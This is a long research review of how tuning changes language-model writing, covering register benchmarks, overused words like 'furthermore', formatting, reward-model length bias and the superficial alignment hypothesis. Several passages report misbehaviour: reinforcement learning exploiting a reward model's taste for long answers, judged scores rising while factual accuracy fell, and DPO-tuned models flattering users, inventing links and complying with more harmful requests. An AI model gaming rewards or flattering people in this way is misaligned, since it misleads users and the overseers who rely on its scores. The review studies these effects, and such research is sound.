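In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) used Biber's features, but not his dimensions, to compare human texts with the output of six 2024 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. They collected 12,000 English texts from academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. They took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each text, gave the first to every model and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction.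 The second chunk was the human author's own continuation.

The researchers then trained a classifier to identify the source of a text from 66 grammatical and lexical features alone. Its accuracy across the seven sources was 66%, compared with 14% for random guessing. Most of its errors confused two sizes of the same model. It misclassified only 4.2% of the models' texts as human.

Tuned models stood out most for constructions that pack information tightly. These are the rates for GPT-4o, with invented examples:

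| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Dodging the punch, he circled left" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he survived is remarkable" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalisation | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
| Phrases joined by "and" | "speed and strength" | 1.9 times |
| Passive with no agent | "The window was broken" | About half |

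The Llama Instruct models showed the same tendencies, while the Llama base models used most features at close to human rates. The 70-billion-parameter models used these features at similar rates to the 8-billion-parameter ones. Some differences from human writing were unrelated to tuning. Both GPT-4o models joined clauses with "and" or "but" less often than people did, whereas all four Llama models, base and tuned, did so more often.

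Reinhart and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish human texts from those of one model at a time. The classifiers could often identify the base models' texts, even though the models' averages were near human. On the Llama base models, a simple method that adds up the evidence from each feature was about 75% accurate, and a method that also considers combinations of features did considerably better. The base models apparently used each construction about as often as people do but combined constructions in unusual ways. They also sometimes repeated themselves, and one text by the smaller base model repeated the name Deborah 308 times.

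Reinhart and colleagues attribute the denser style to instruction tuning. But Meta's Instruct models had also been through preference tuning, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two stages. The researchers also kept only the texts for which all six models had produced a usable continuation, which reduced the number of texts from 12,000 to 8,290. Some of the discarded outputs were refusals, which are about as large a change in content as a model can make. The filter therefore removed some of the clearest changes in content before the researchers compared style.

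### Measuring shifts on Biber's dimensions

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) applied the same continuation design to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and to both English and Czech. A companion paper, *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025), describes the texts. AI Brown consists of continuations of 500 samples of British writing from many genres, and AI Koditex of continuations of 676 Czech samples. The models received the first 500 words of each sample, and the rest served as the human reference.

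Human authors also vary their style within a text, so the benchmark compares each model's shift with that natural variation. For each dimension,

normalised shift = average of (human continuation − model continuation) / SE of (human continuation − human opening)

where SE is the standard error, a measure of how precisely a sample fixes an average. Suppose human continuations average −3 on Dimension 1 and a model's continuations average −7, a gap of 4 points. Suppose also that the difference between the two parts of a human text has a standard deviation of 9 points. With 500 texts the standard error is 9/√500, or about 0.4, so the normalised shift is 4/0.4 = 10. A single overall score comes from squaring the six shifts, adding them and taking the square root. Shifts of 10, 1, 15, 5, 7 and 0 give √400 = 20.

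Because a standard error shrinks as a sample grows, the same 4-point gap would score 20 instead of 10 with 2,000 texts. The benchmark is therefore good for ranking models on the same texts, but its scores don't directly measure how different the writing feels to a reader.

In English, most models moved texts towards the informational end of Dimension 1 and the non-abstract end of Dimension 5. The informational shift fits the noun-heavy style that Reinhart and colleagues found, and the non-abstract shift fits GPT-4o's avoidance of passives. Narrative style (Dimension 2) and on-the-spot elaboration (Dimension 6) hardly changed. The most consistent shift was on Dimension 3, which Milička and colleagues describe as a move towards explicit reference. Their table puts explicit reference at the low end of the scale, but Biber gives explicit texts high scores, so the direction of this shift is less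 certain than its size.

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B was closest to human style overall, with an average shift comparable to the difference between two parts of a human text. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well, particularly on Dimension 3, but it still shifted significantly on Dimensions 1, 2 and 4. Its training data ends in June 2021, before ChatGPT's writing had spread across the web, and Milička and colleagues compare it to steel made before the first atomic tests, which is free of fallout. The tuned Llama 3.1 405B failed completely on some texts, which clustered at about −30 on Dimension 1. A tuned model's average shift can therefore reflect a mild shift in most texts and complete failure in a few.

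The tuned models also received different prompts. Base models received only the passage. Tuned models tended to summarise or assess it rather than continue it, so they also received a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's text) to continue in the same manner and style for at least 5,000 words. Any difference between base and tuned models in this study could therefore come partly from this instruction.

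System prompts can have a large effect. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo a second time with the long prompt that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT, adding a request to continue after each passage. The style of its English texts then resembled that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o more than its own style with the short prompt. The refusal rate also rose from 0% to 7%. This suggests that part of what people recognise as an assistant's register comes from prompts that address the model as an assistant and is not fixed in the model.

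*Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing* (Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models across eight genres and found that the main signs of machine writing remained even when prompts asked for human-like text. This finding can be reconciled with the previous one if a prompt can change a model's register a lot without bringing it closer to human writing.

The fine-grained results also varied by genre. Between the completion and chat versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the shifts on the first two dimensions came mainly from fiction, including mysteries, romance and humour, while journalism and academic prose changed little. The companion paper makes clear that OpenAI had tuned both versions, although the benchmark paper at one point calls the completion version a base model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that tuning a base model changes fiction more than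 journalism or academic prose. Davinci-002, the one older model that really was a base model, showed no strong genre effect when Milička and colleagues compared it with people.

The comparison between base and tuned models failed in Czech. At temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token, davinci-002 repeated itself endlessly. At temperature 1 it wrote text that Milička and colleagues liken to nonsense poetry. Neither version of Llama 3.1 405B produced usable Czech. The models that did were much further from human style than they had been in English. Claude 3 Opus had the best overall score, close to 40, which was about as bad as the worst English scores. The Czech scores cover more texts and eight dimensions instead of six, but together these differences would raise an otherwise equal score by only about a third. The evidence that base models write more like people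 therefore comes from English. The figures given here are from the preprint of the benchmark study, and John Benjamins has since published a journal version.

### Less varied grammar in news writing

A style can also change by becoming more uniform. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles with versions that models wrote from the headline and the first three words. The older models, from 2023, were base versions of LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral. The newer models were tuned: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, a later Mistral and three sizes of Qwen 2.5.

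To analyse the sentences, the researchers used the English Resource Grammar, a detailed set of grammatical rules that linguists wrote by hand. It identifies the constructions in a sentence and the lexical type of each word, meaning its grammatical behaviour, such as a verb that takes an object. They then measured variety with two indices that ecologists use for species. If construction i makes up a share pᵢ of all the constructions in a corpus, then

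Shannon index = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Simpson index = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

A writer who uses four constructions equally often scores 1.39 on the Shannon index and 0.75 on the Simpson index. A writer who uses one of the four 70% of the time and the others 10% each scores 0.94 and 0.48.

The journalists used the most varied constructions, followed by the older models and then the newer ones. The older models used more varied lexical types than the journalists did, while the newer models used much less varied types than the older ones. The journalists' writing barely changed between 2023 and 2025. About a third of the journalists' sentences had 15 words or fewer. The share was slightly higher for the older models and between 1% and 4% for the newer ones.

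Gude and colleagues suggest that tuning may have narrowed the models' range, but much else changed between the two generations, including the model families, their sizes and their training data. The newer models were also told to act as a professional journalist and write a single paragraph of several sentences, for instance two or three, which may have discouraged short sentences. Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, had already analysed the same 2023 texts and found that the older base models' grammar clustered together, clearly apart from that of the journalists.

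The newer models tended to leave out names, dates and measurements, and GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone, which comes close to a difference in content. Gude and colleagues suspect that these omissions come from training meant to reduce false statements. If they are right, a change in which claims the models make has shown up as a change in grammar. The models were given only a headline and three words, so they had to recall or invent any date or quotation they supplied. The older models' more human-like grammar may therefore come partly from invented details, but the researchers did not check whether the details were true.

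### The case that tuning is not the cause

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) instead concludes that base models already diverge strongly from human writing and that tuning does not make this worse. The study tracked 24 features, mostly punctuation, stock phrases and layout, in 13 existing models. Each model wrote 1,000 answers to 15 essay-style prompts, such as a request to analyse the causes of climate change. Mahapatra divided the model's rate for each feature by the rate in a large training corpus, so a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, then averaged the ratios.

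Four base models had tuned counterparts:

| Pair | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if no real difference existed. None of the four p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and Mahapatra concludes that tuning has no effect, but failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none. The average more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and the ratios vary so much between features that a test on 24 of them would detect only very large effects. The Mistral pair also combines different versions of the model.

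The averages can depend heavily on a single feature and on the choice of baseline corpus. More than four-fifths of the figure for the tuned OLMo model comes from section headings in the format that chatbots use. The model used these headings about 2,100 times as often as they appear in Dolma, its baseline corpus. But they are about 800 times as common in the Pile, which Mahapatra used as the baseline for most of the other models. Measured against the Pile, the same OLMo answers would have had only about 2.6 times the baseline rate of headings.

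A more basic problem is that the study compared essays with a general mixture of text. An essay by a person would also contain "in conclusion" more often than the average web page. Mahapatra acknowledges this and calls it context shift, meaning that people mostly ask models for explanations, so the models mostly write in that style. Context shift probably accounts for much of the divergence in the base models. Rallapalli and colleagues likewise found that genre affects style more than whether the writer is a person or a model does.

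The continuation studies largely avoid this problem because they compare each model's text with a human text of the same genre, which makes them better evidence on the effect of tuning. They still find that tuned models diverge more from the human text than base models do, even when the passage comes from a novel or a television script. However, their only true pairs of base and tuned models are versions of Llama, so the evidence for a denser style after tuning is strong for that family but more limited for others.

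### Models of 2026

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) extend the evidence to newer models and to a second model family with a public base version. They collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and essays from base and tuned versions of smaller Llama and Olmo models. They looked for constructions that slow readers down, such as verbs with unlikely subjects ("the function swallows the error") and stacked nouns.

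To separate wording from meaning, Clark and colleagues machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back into English. If a construction becomes rarer after the round trip, the language model could have said roughly the same thing without it. On this test, the leading models overused rare word pairs, unlikely subjects and clauses that omit an optional "that". Text from the Llama models and the Olmo 3 base model changed little. Within the Olmo family, the effects were larger in the Instruct model than in the base model, and larger still in the version trained to reason at length.

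Translation can lose a hedge or blur a detail, so it preserves meaning only approximately. Translation programs also tend to make text more ordinary, but that alone can't explain the result, because the base models' text went through the same process and changed much less. The pattern is also not inevitable in strong models, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of these difficult features.

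Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, not preference tuning. Human raters tend to favour longer answers, whereas a program that checks a sum does not assess how readable the working is. To test the idea, they trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences, rewarding correct sentences and penalising long ones. Each event had a longer and a shorter correct sentence, usually differing by an optional word such as "that".

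Without a constraint keeping the model close to its original state, any length penalty made it choose the shorter form almost every time, whereas people choose between the two forms according to context. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model, like the KL term in RLHF, made the change more gradual. The preference for shorter forms also spread to "that" constructions not used in training, but to only one of four unrelated kinds of construction. The experiment is small and does not involve preference tuning, but it shows that training can change a model's grammar without changing its claims. This was possible because the reward checked content separately from length.

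### Why register scores reveal little about claims

In the continuation studies, models often had no fact to get right. A continuation of a romance novel is neither true nor false, and the system prompt in Milička and colleagues' benchmark told tuned models that the text "does not need to be factually correct". A model that wrote perfect newspaper prose would score well whether it invented an election result or reported the real one, so the benchmark cannot show whether tuning changes how often models invent facts.

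The scoring method would miss most changes in claims, even in factual texts. The 500-word text in the earlier scoring example contained seven uses of "not". An eighth would raise the Dimension 1 score from 4.0 to about 4.3, whether it corrected a spelling rule or reversed the main conclusion. Replacing "500" with "4,900" in a text would leave the score unchanged.

Some changes in content occurred, but the researchers' procedures removed them or counted them as style. Milička and colleagues deleted refusals and opening remarks such as "Certainly!" from the cleaned texts of AI Brown and AI Koditex. When a model replaced the requested continuation with a different, apparently safer story, they kept it, reasonably, because the substitution reflected the model's training. The benchmark then counts any difference in grammar between the two stories as a shift in register, even though the model has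 changed the subject. Distinguishing changes in content from changes in style requires measuring claims as well as grammar.

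## Overused words, formatting and the preferences that reward them

Researchers can tell little from a finished assistant's grammar score about which stage of training changed its writing. They can trace word choice, length and layout more easily, because they can count these in the answers that raters chose as well as in the tuned model's output. These counts suggest that preference tuning can turn raters' mild tastes into strong habits in the model. In some cases, tuning also raises a model's scores without improving its claims.

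### Words that become more common after base training

After ChatGPT's release in 2022, words such as "delve" and "intricate" suddenly became more common in scientific abstracts, probably because scientists were writing with language models. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) found no evidence that the models' architecture or training data caused them to overuse such words, and mixed evidence on whether RLHF did.

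Comparing a model's writing only with human writing cannot show whether the model picked up a habit during base training or later. Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026) therefore compare three sets of texts in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, using a measure they call the Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS) score. They took 42,000 biomedical abstracts from the PubMed database, all from the decade before ChatGPT, and split each near the middle. The second half served as the human text. In each of six model families (Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi), a base model and its tuned counterpart each continued the first half.

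Software then checked which words appeared in 50-word stretches of each text, treating "delve" and "delves" as one word. Recording only whether a word appears prevents one repetitive text from distorting the result. Let H, B and T be the shares of human, base-model and tuned-model stretches that contain a given word. Then

TPS = min(T − H, T − B) − max(0, B − H)

The first part is the amount by which the tuned model's usage exceeds people's or the base model's, whichever amount is smaller. The second part subtracts any overuse the base model already showed.

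*Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026), a companion paper, gives the example of a word found in 10% of human stretches, 12% of base-model stretches and 20% of tuned-model stretches. The tuned model's rate is 0.10 above the human rate and 0.08 above the base model's. The base model's rate is 0.02 above the human rate, so the score is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. If the base model had used the word in 18% of stretches instead of 12%, the score would be 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06.

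Only some of the overuse arose after base training. The share of stretches containing "suggest" is 9.3 percentage points higher for tuned models than for people, but it is 9.6 points higher for base models, so tuning did not create that habit. For "furthermore", tuned models exceed people by 7.7 points, and the word's TPS score of 0.075 means that nearly all of the excess arose after base training. "Additionally" (0.065), "highlight" (0.057), "crucial" (0.052) and "could" (0.053), a possible hedge, also score highly.

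Common words score highest, led by "to" (0.130) and "these" (0.112), partly because the score measures absolute differences, which are small for rare words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, instead measured relative change between the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B. They found that "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. Even at the higher rate, only about one 50-word stretch in 390 would contain it, so the increase would add less than 0.003 to a TPS score.

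When Ming and colleagues combined the word scores over whole texts, the tuned models scored higher than their base models in all six families, by 73% for Falcon 3 and 19% for Llama 3.1. This was almost guaranteed, since a word gets a positive score only if the tuned model uses it more. The difference between families is more informative because it suggests that some developers' training recipes change vocabulary more than others do.

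Juzek and colleagues found that in five of the six model families, the tuned models' overall word use was closer to people's than the base models' was. That advantage shrank or reversed when they counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The test may also have disadvantaged base models, because the researchers ran every model at temperature 0, which can make base models repetitive.

Despite its name, the TPS score does not separate preference tuning from instruction tuning, as Ming and colleagues acknowledge. They use "preference learning stage" for all training after the base stage. A model could have learned "furthermore" from the example answers used in instruction tuning. Applying the formula to OLMo's intermediate checkpoints would test this directly.

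### Whether raters prefer the overused words

Juzek and Ward also tested the link by asking people to make the kind of comparison that preference tuning uses. They reduced 50 abstracts to keywords and had the tuned Llama model write 500 new abstracts from each set. They discarded those containing the best-known "AI words", including "delve", because readers had begun to react against them. They then selected 30 pairs from the rest, matched for length, in which one abstract contained many more of the words that had become common after tuning.

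The researchers recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. In the 4,039 ratings that remained after quality checks, participants preferred the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a hundred experiments.

A preference this slight can still have a large effect. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. If β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, is 0.1, the ideal tuned model multiplies the odds of the preferred version by e^(0.096/0.1), or about 2.6. Two versions that were equally likely before tuning would then have probabilities of 72% and 28%. With a β of 0.5, the split would be only 55% to 45%. The same raters'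 preferences could therefore produce anything from a barely noticeable habit to a conspicuous one, depending on β.

The experiment makes it more plausible that preference tuning causes word overuse, but does not prove it. The abstracts in each pair shared keywords and were similar in length, but the model wrote them separately, so they could differ in their claims or clarity as well as their vocabulary. As a quality check, some texts included an instruction partway through to click the left-hand button, and the researchers excluded 158 of the 400 participants for failing these checks. Many of them had probably been choosing between abstracts without reading them through, and people who rate that way can respond only to an overall impression.

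### From a mild preference to very long answers

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, contains raters' judgements on about 40,000 pairs of answers. The raters could search the web to check facts, and those who judged science and coding answers needed relevant qualifications or experience. The answers they preferred were on average 9% longer than the rejected ones for general questions, 11% for science and 19% for code, but only 4% in the multilingual part of the data.

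The researchers trained one reward model on the three English-language parts and another on the multilingual part. They then used each to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct further by reinforcement learning. Meta had already tuned this model, so the comparison shows the effect of an additional round of preference tuning. The table gives averages per answer on MT Bench (a set of test conversations) and AI judges' scores on two benchmarks.

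| | Before | After training with the English reward model | After training with the multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1,828 | 6,920 | 1,830 |
| Headings | 0.7 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Bold markers | 3.2 | 15.4 | 3.1 |
| List items | 5.1 | 16.5 | 5.0 |
| MT Bench score | 8.29 | 9.24 | 8.81 |
| Arena Hard score | 62.4 | 87.0 | 69.8 |

A preference for answers that were 9% to 19% longer led to answers nearly four times as long. Wang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning exploited the reward model's bias toward long answers and pushed answers far beyond the lengths in the reward model's training data. But the size of an imbalance in the data does not reliably predict the size of the change. Preferred answers in the multilingual data had more than three times as many headings as rejected ones, yet the model trained with the reward model from that data added very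 few.

The multilingual run also shows that scores can rise without longer answers. It achieved about 55% of the English run's gain on MT Bench and 30% on Arena Hard. The rest of the English run's gain might come from better answers, the judges' preference for longer ones, or both.

A longer answer usually makes more claims, so extra length changes content as well as form. Wang and colleagues print a model's answers to a request for a folk tune in ABC notation, which writes music with letters. The original model gave a tune and a short explanation. After training with the English reward model, it added a guide to the notation, advice on software and tips for composers. Some of the new material is wrong. According to the guide, an apostrophe shifts a note by a semitone, but it actually raises the note by an octave.

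Wang and colleagues suggest that such elaborate answers are most useful to beginners, and that many of the raters who judged general questions may have been beginners on niche topics like this one. Beginners are also least likely to notice the mistake about the apostrophe.

### Reading the preferences before training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a model would learn from preference data before training it. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, the open dataset behind the Olmo 3 models. Their main tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a refusal or a discussion of scripture.

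The researchers grouped related features and measured how much more often each group was active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. They used these differences to predict which groups would become more active in the model's answers after DPO, then trained the model to test the predictions. Across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how the groups' activity changed. For particular kinds of prompt, they accounted for 58%, partly because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

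This study isolates the effect of preference tuning better than the TPS score does, because it compares the same model after instruction tuning and again after DPO. After DPO, the model used more bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes. Its content changed too. It complied with more harmful requests, invented more web links when users raised sensitive subjects, and more often praised users who proposed speculative physics. On general tests of sycophancy, however, the instruction-tuned model already scored high and DPO made little difference, so preference tuning was not the main source of sycophancy here.

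Bhalla and colleagues also tried to stop the model from learning some of these habits. One method, reward shaping, replaces the reward r with

r′ = r − λs

where s measures how strongly an answer shows an unwanted feature and λ sets the size of the penalty. Another method removes the relevant tokens from the training data. The best versions of both brought formatting back to roughly its level before DPO with little loss of accuracy on general benchmarks. This is good evidence that much of the formatting is separable from what the model can do.

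The habits were harder to separate, since discouraging one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too, though penalties based on the autoencoder's narrower features had fewer side effects. Even the best method gave a statistically reliable improvement only for the invented links, not for the physics flattery. The researchers suggest that the flattery was hard to isolate because it was too closely connected to the model's wider behaviour and the data contained too few clear examples of it.

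### A model with less formatting after tuning

Tuning can also remove formatting. For *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B each write ten essays of about 1,000 words. The base model's 8,186 words contained four em dashes (0.49 per 1,000 words) and 28 pieces of markdown, the plain-text code for headings, bold and lists. The tuned model's 9,241 words contained no em dashes and five pieces of markdown.

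Four em dashes are too few to establish a precise rate, but the result contrasts with that of Bhalla and colleagues, who started from the same base model and found that the preference stage of their recipe increased both em dashes and markdown. The two comparisons cover different stages, since Freeburg's spans all of Meta's tuning, but together they suggest that the direction of the change depends on the recipe. Mahapatra's results, which also differed between model families, are consistent with this.

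Freeburg found equally large differences among tuned models from different companies. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, while two tuned Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 used only 1.4, which suggests a developer can change this rate between versions. But OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the base versions of their models, so nobody outside those companies can tell how much of the models' em-dash use came from tuning.

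### When style stands in for substance

Preferring headings or em dashes does little harm if raters can also tell which answer is right. Wang and colleagues' tests of their reward models on RM-Bench show what can happen when style and correctness conflict. The benchmark pairs a correct answer with one that contains a deliberate error, sometimes only a single changed word.

| How often the reward model preferred the concise correct answer | English reward model | Multilingual reward model |
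|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer was also concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| The wrong answer was longer | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| The wrong answer was longer and used markdown | 54.9% | 76.7% |

The two reward models identified the correct answer equally well when the answers had the same style. The English model could evidently detect most of the errors, but length and layout often outweighed them. When both favoured the wrong answer, it did little better than chance.

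Preference data can create this problem even if no rater ever wants a false answer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a widely used collection of preference data. When only one of the two answers used lists, it won 65.5% of the time. Suppose that raters who cannot check the facts choose the answer with the list at that rate, while raters who can check always choose the true answer. If a true answer in plain prose competes with a false one in a list, and a share c of raters can check, then

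chance that the true answer wins = c + (1 − c) × 0.345

The true answer wins most comparisons only if c, the share of raters who check, is above about 24%. Below that, training on these comparisons favors the false answer. This is a simplification, since answers with lists may also have been better in other ways, but it shows that the outcome can depend on a minority of careful raters.

Reward models can also learn preferences that most people do not share. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of reward models trained on Skywork. The reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases on average, with disagreement above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists,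 which people also liked. Across the five features, the correlation between a feature and people's choices was slightly negative (−0.12), while its correlation with a reward model's choices was positive (+0.36).

Commercial models acting as judges were especially biased toward flattery. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. When developers use such judges to label preference data, models trained on that data can acquire the same bias.

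Of these features, vagueness has the most effect on what a model says. In one of the study's examples, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer says only that exercise helps with weight, body composition, health and well-being. It leaves out the claims a reader could check, so rewarding vagueness can make a model's errors harder to find. Raters usually dislike expressed uncertainty, but a vague answer can avoid this by sounding fully confident.

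Developers can partly correct these preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the exaggerated feature, and average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell most for vagueness and jargon. For flattery, it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did and the extra training widened the gap.

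In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked AI judges, mainly versions of GPT-4, to rate answers overall and on five qualities, including style and correctness. Across the models they tested, the style rating correlated almost perfectly with the overall rating (0.999), while the correctness rating correlated less closely (0.88).

Next, the researchers altered one model's answers. Changing one important fact in each answer reduced the judged score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone reduced it by 96%. Sarcasm is the larger change because it affects every sentence, but a user relying on the altered fact would be worse off with the wrong answer.

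They also compared three instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B before and after DPO. The table shows their judged scores on Arena Hard and their average accuracy on world-knowledge tests, which have known answers.

| Instruction-tuning data | Judged score before and after DPO | World knowledge before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 |
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 |
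| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 |

In every case, the judge rated the answers higher while the model got fewer facts right. The losses were small, and some other qualities improved. The Magpie model, for example, gained five points on safety tests. All three models were small by current standards. But only DPO changed within each row, so instruction tuning cannot explain the results.

All three models learned from UltraFeedback, whose AI raters were meant to favour truthfulness but could reward accuracy only when they recognised it.

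## Tests of whether tuning only brings out what the base model already had

The changes described so far, from denser grammar to longer answers, would matter less if tuning only taught a model how to present what it already knew. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*, where "alignment" means any training that turns a base model into an assistant. According to the hypothesis, a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in base training. Later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

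To test whether tuning only brings out what the base model already had, Zhou and colleagues built LIMA by training a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 examples of good answers, with no preference tuning. People compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants from April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had been through RLHF.

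A strong base model evidently needs few examples to become a usable assistant, but those examples may change more than the format of its answers. Thirteen of LIMA's 1,000 training answers fully or partly refused a harmful request, and the tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. If it learned to refuse from those 13 answers, they changed the content of its responses as well as the format.

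### What a model could say and what it does say

Evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis mostly concerns whether a change is recoverable, meaning that the base model could have produced the new answer given enough attempts or a suitable prompt. A recoverable change does not necessarily preserve content, which requires the tuned model to make the same claims as before, with the same commitment. This distinction matters because users are affected by the claims they actually receive.

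Recoverability is almost automatic in preference tuning, because the ideal tuned model only reweights answers that the reference model could already give. In the earlier example, tuning raised the chance of "yes" from 30% to 76%, which reversed the model's usual answer. But a researcher who drew five answers from the reference model would still have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one "yes".

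Instruction tuning doesn't guarantee that the base model could already produce the tuned model's answers, and in practice neither does preference tuning, so researchers still have to test whether it can. Even if it can, tuning may still have changed the claims that users receive.

### Comparing models token by token

The best-known early support for the hypothesis comes from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the tuned version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and recorded how highly the base model ranked the tuned model's next token.

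Lin and colleagues checked how highly the base model ranked each token the tuned model chose. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower. The token ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and the beginning of "Remember", while the facts that answered a question mostly appeared at unshifted positions. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and agreed more as it went on. Two other pairs, whose tuned models had only instruction tuning, gave similar results, so the pattern is not specific to preference tuning.

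The frequently shifted tokens also include "cannot" and "sorry", which often introduce a refusal. The method also makes the two models' predictions likely to match, because the base model is always given the text the tuned model has already written. Suppose a tuned model writes a 20-token answer approving the mistaken calculation about the water tank. The base model might assign a low probability only to the opening "Yes", since approval follows naturally from that word. The comparison would then count 95% of the tokens as unshifted, although the advice is to hang the tank. If the base model had ranked "Yes" second, the answer would contain no shifted tokens.

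Lin and colleagues also got base models to act as assistants without tuning them. Their prompt, URIAL, contains general instructions and as few as three sample answers in an assistant's style. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or outscored their tuned counterparts on the researchers' tests. This is stronger evidence than the token comparison that tuned behavior can be recovered from a base model, because the base models had to write the whole answer themselves.

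### Many answers combined into one

When asked the same question repeatedly, a tuned model usually gives less varied answers than a base model. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, investigated whether useful information is lost along with the variety. They used 434 short questions on disputed subjects, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and 50 open-ended ones, such as how to manage time better. They drew five answers to each question from the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B.

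The researchers measured the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of distinct word stems found in both by the number found in either. Average similarity rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the tuned one on the disputed questions, and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the open-ended questions.

Much of this apparent loss of variety has a harmless explanation. The tuned model no longer produced irrelevant material, such as a block of computer data in reply to an ordinary question. Its answers were also much longer, about eleven times as long on the disputed questions, and combined points that the base model had spread over several answers. Lake and colleagues found that most of the information that only the base model had given was unhelpful.

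Tuning also changed the model's stance. GPT-4 classified each answer to a disputed question as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly answered "yes" or "no", while the tuned model mostly presented both sides. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where separate answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers a range of reasonable views.

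Lake and colleagues take their results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the change they found is in which information an answer contains. Suppose a base model tells 60 people "yes" and 40 people "no", while the tuned model gives all 100 both sides. Although both sets of answers may contain the same arguments overall, each person now gets a different, less committed answer. That is probably an improvement where the evidence is divided, but less clearly one for the dinosaur question.

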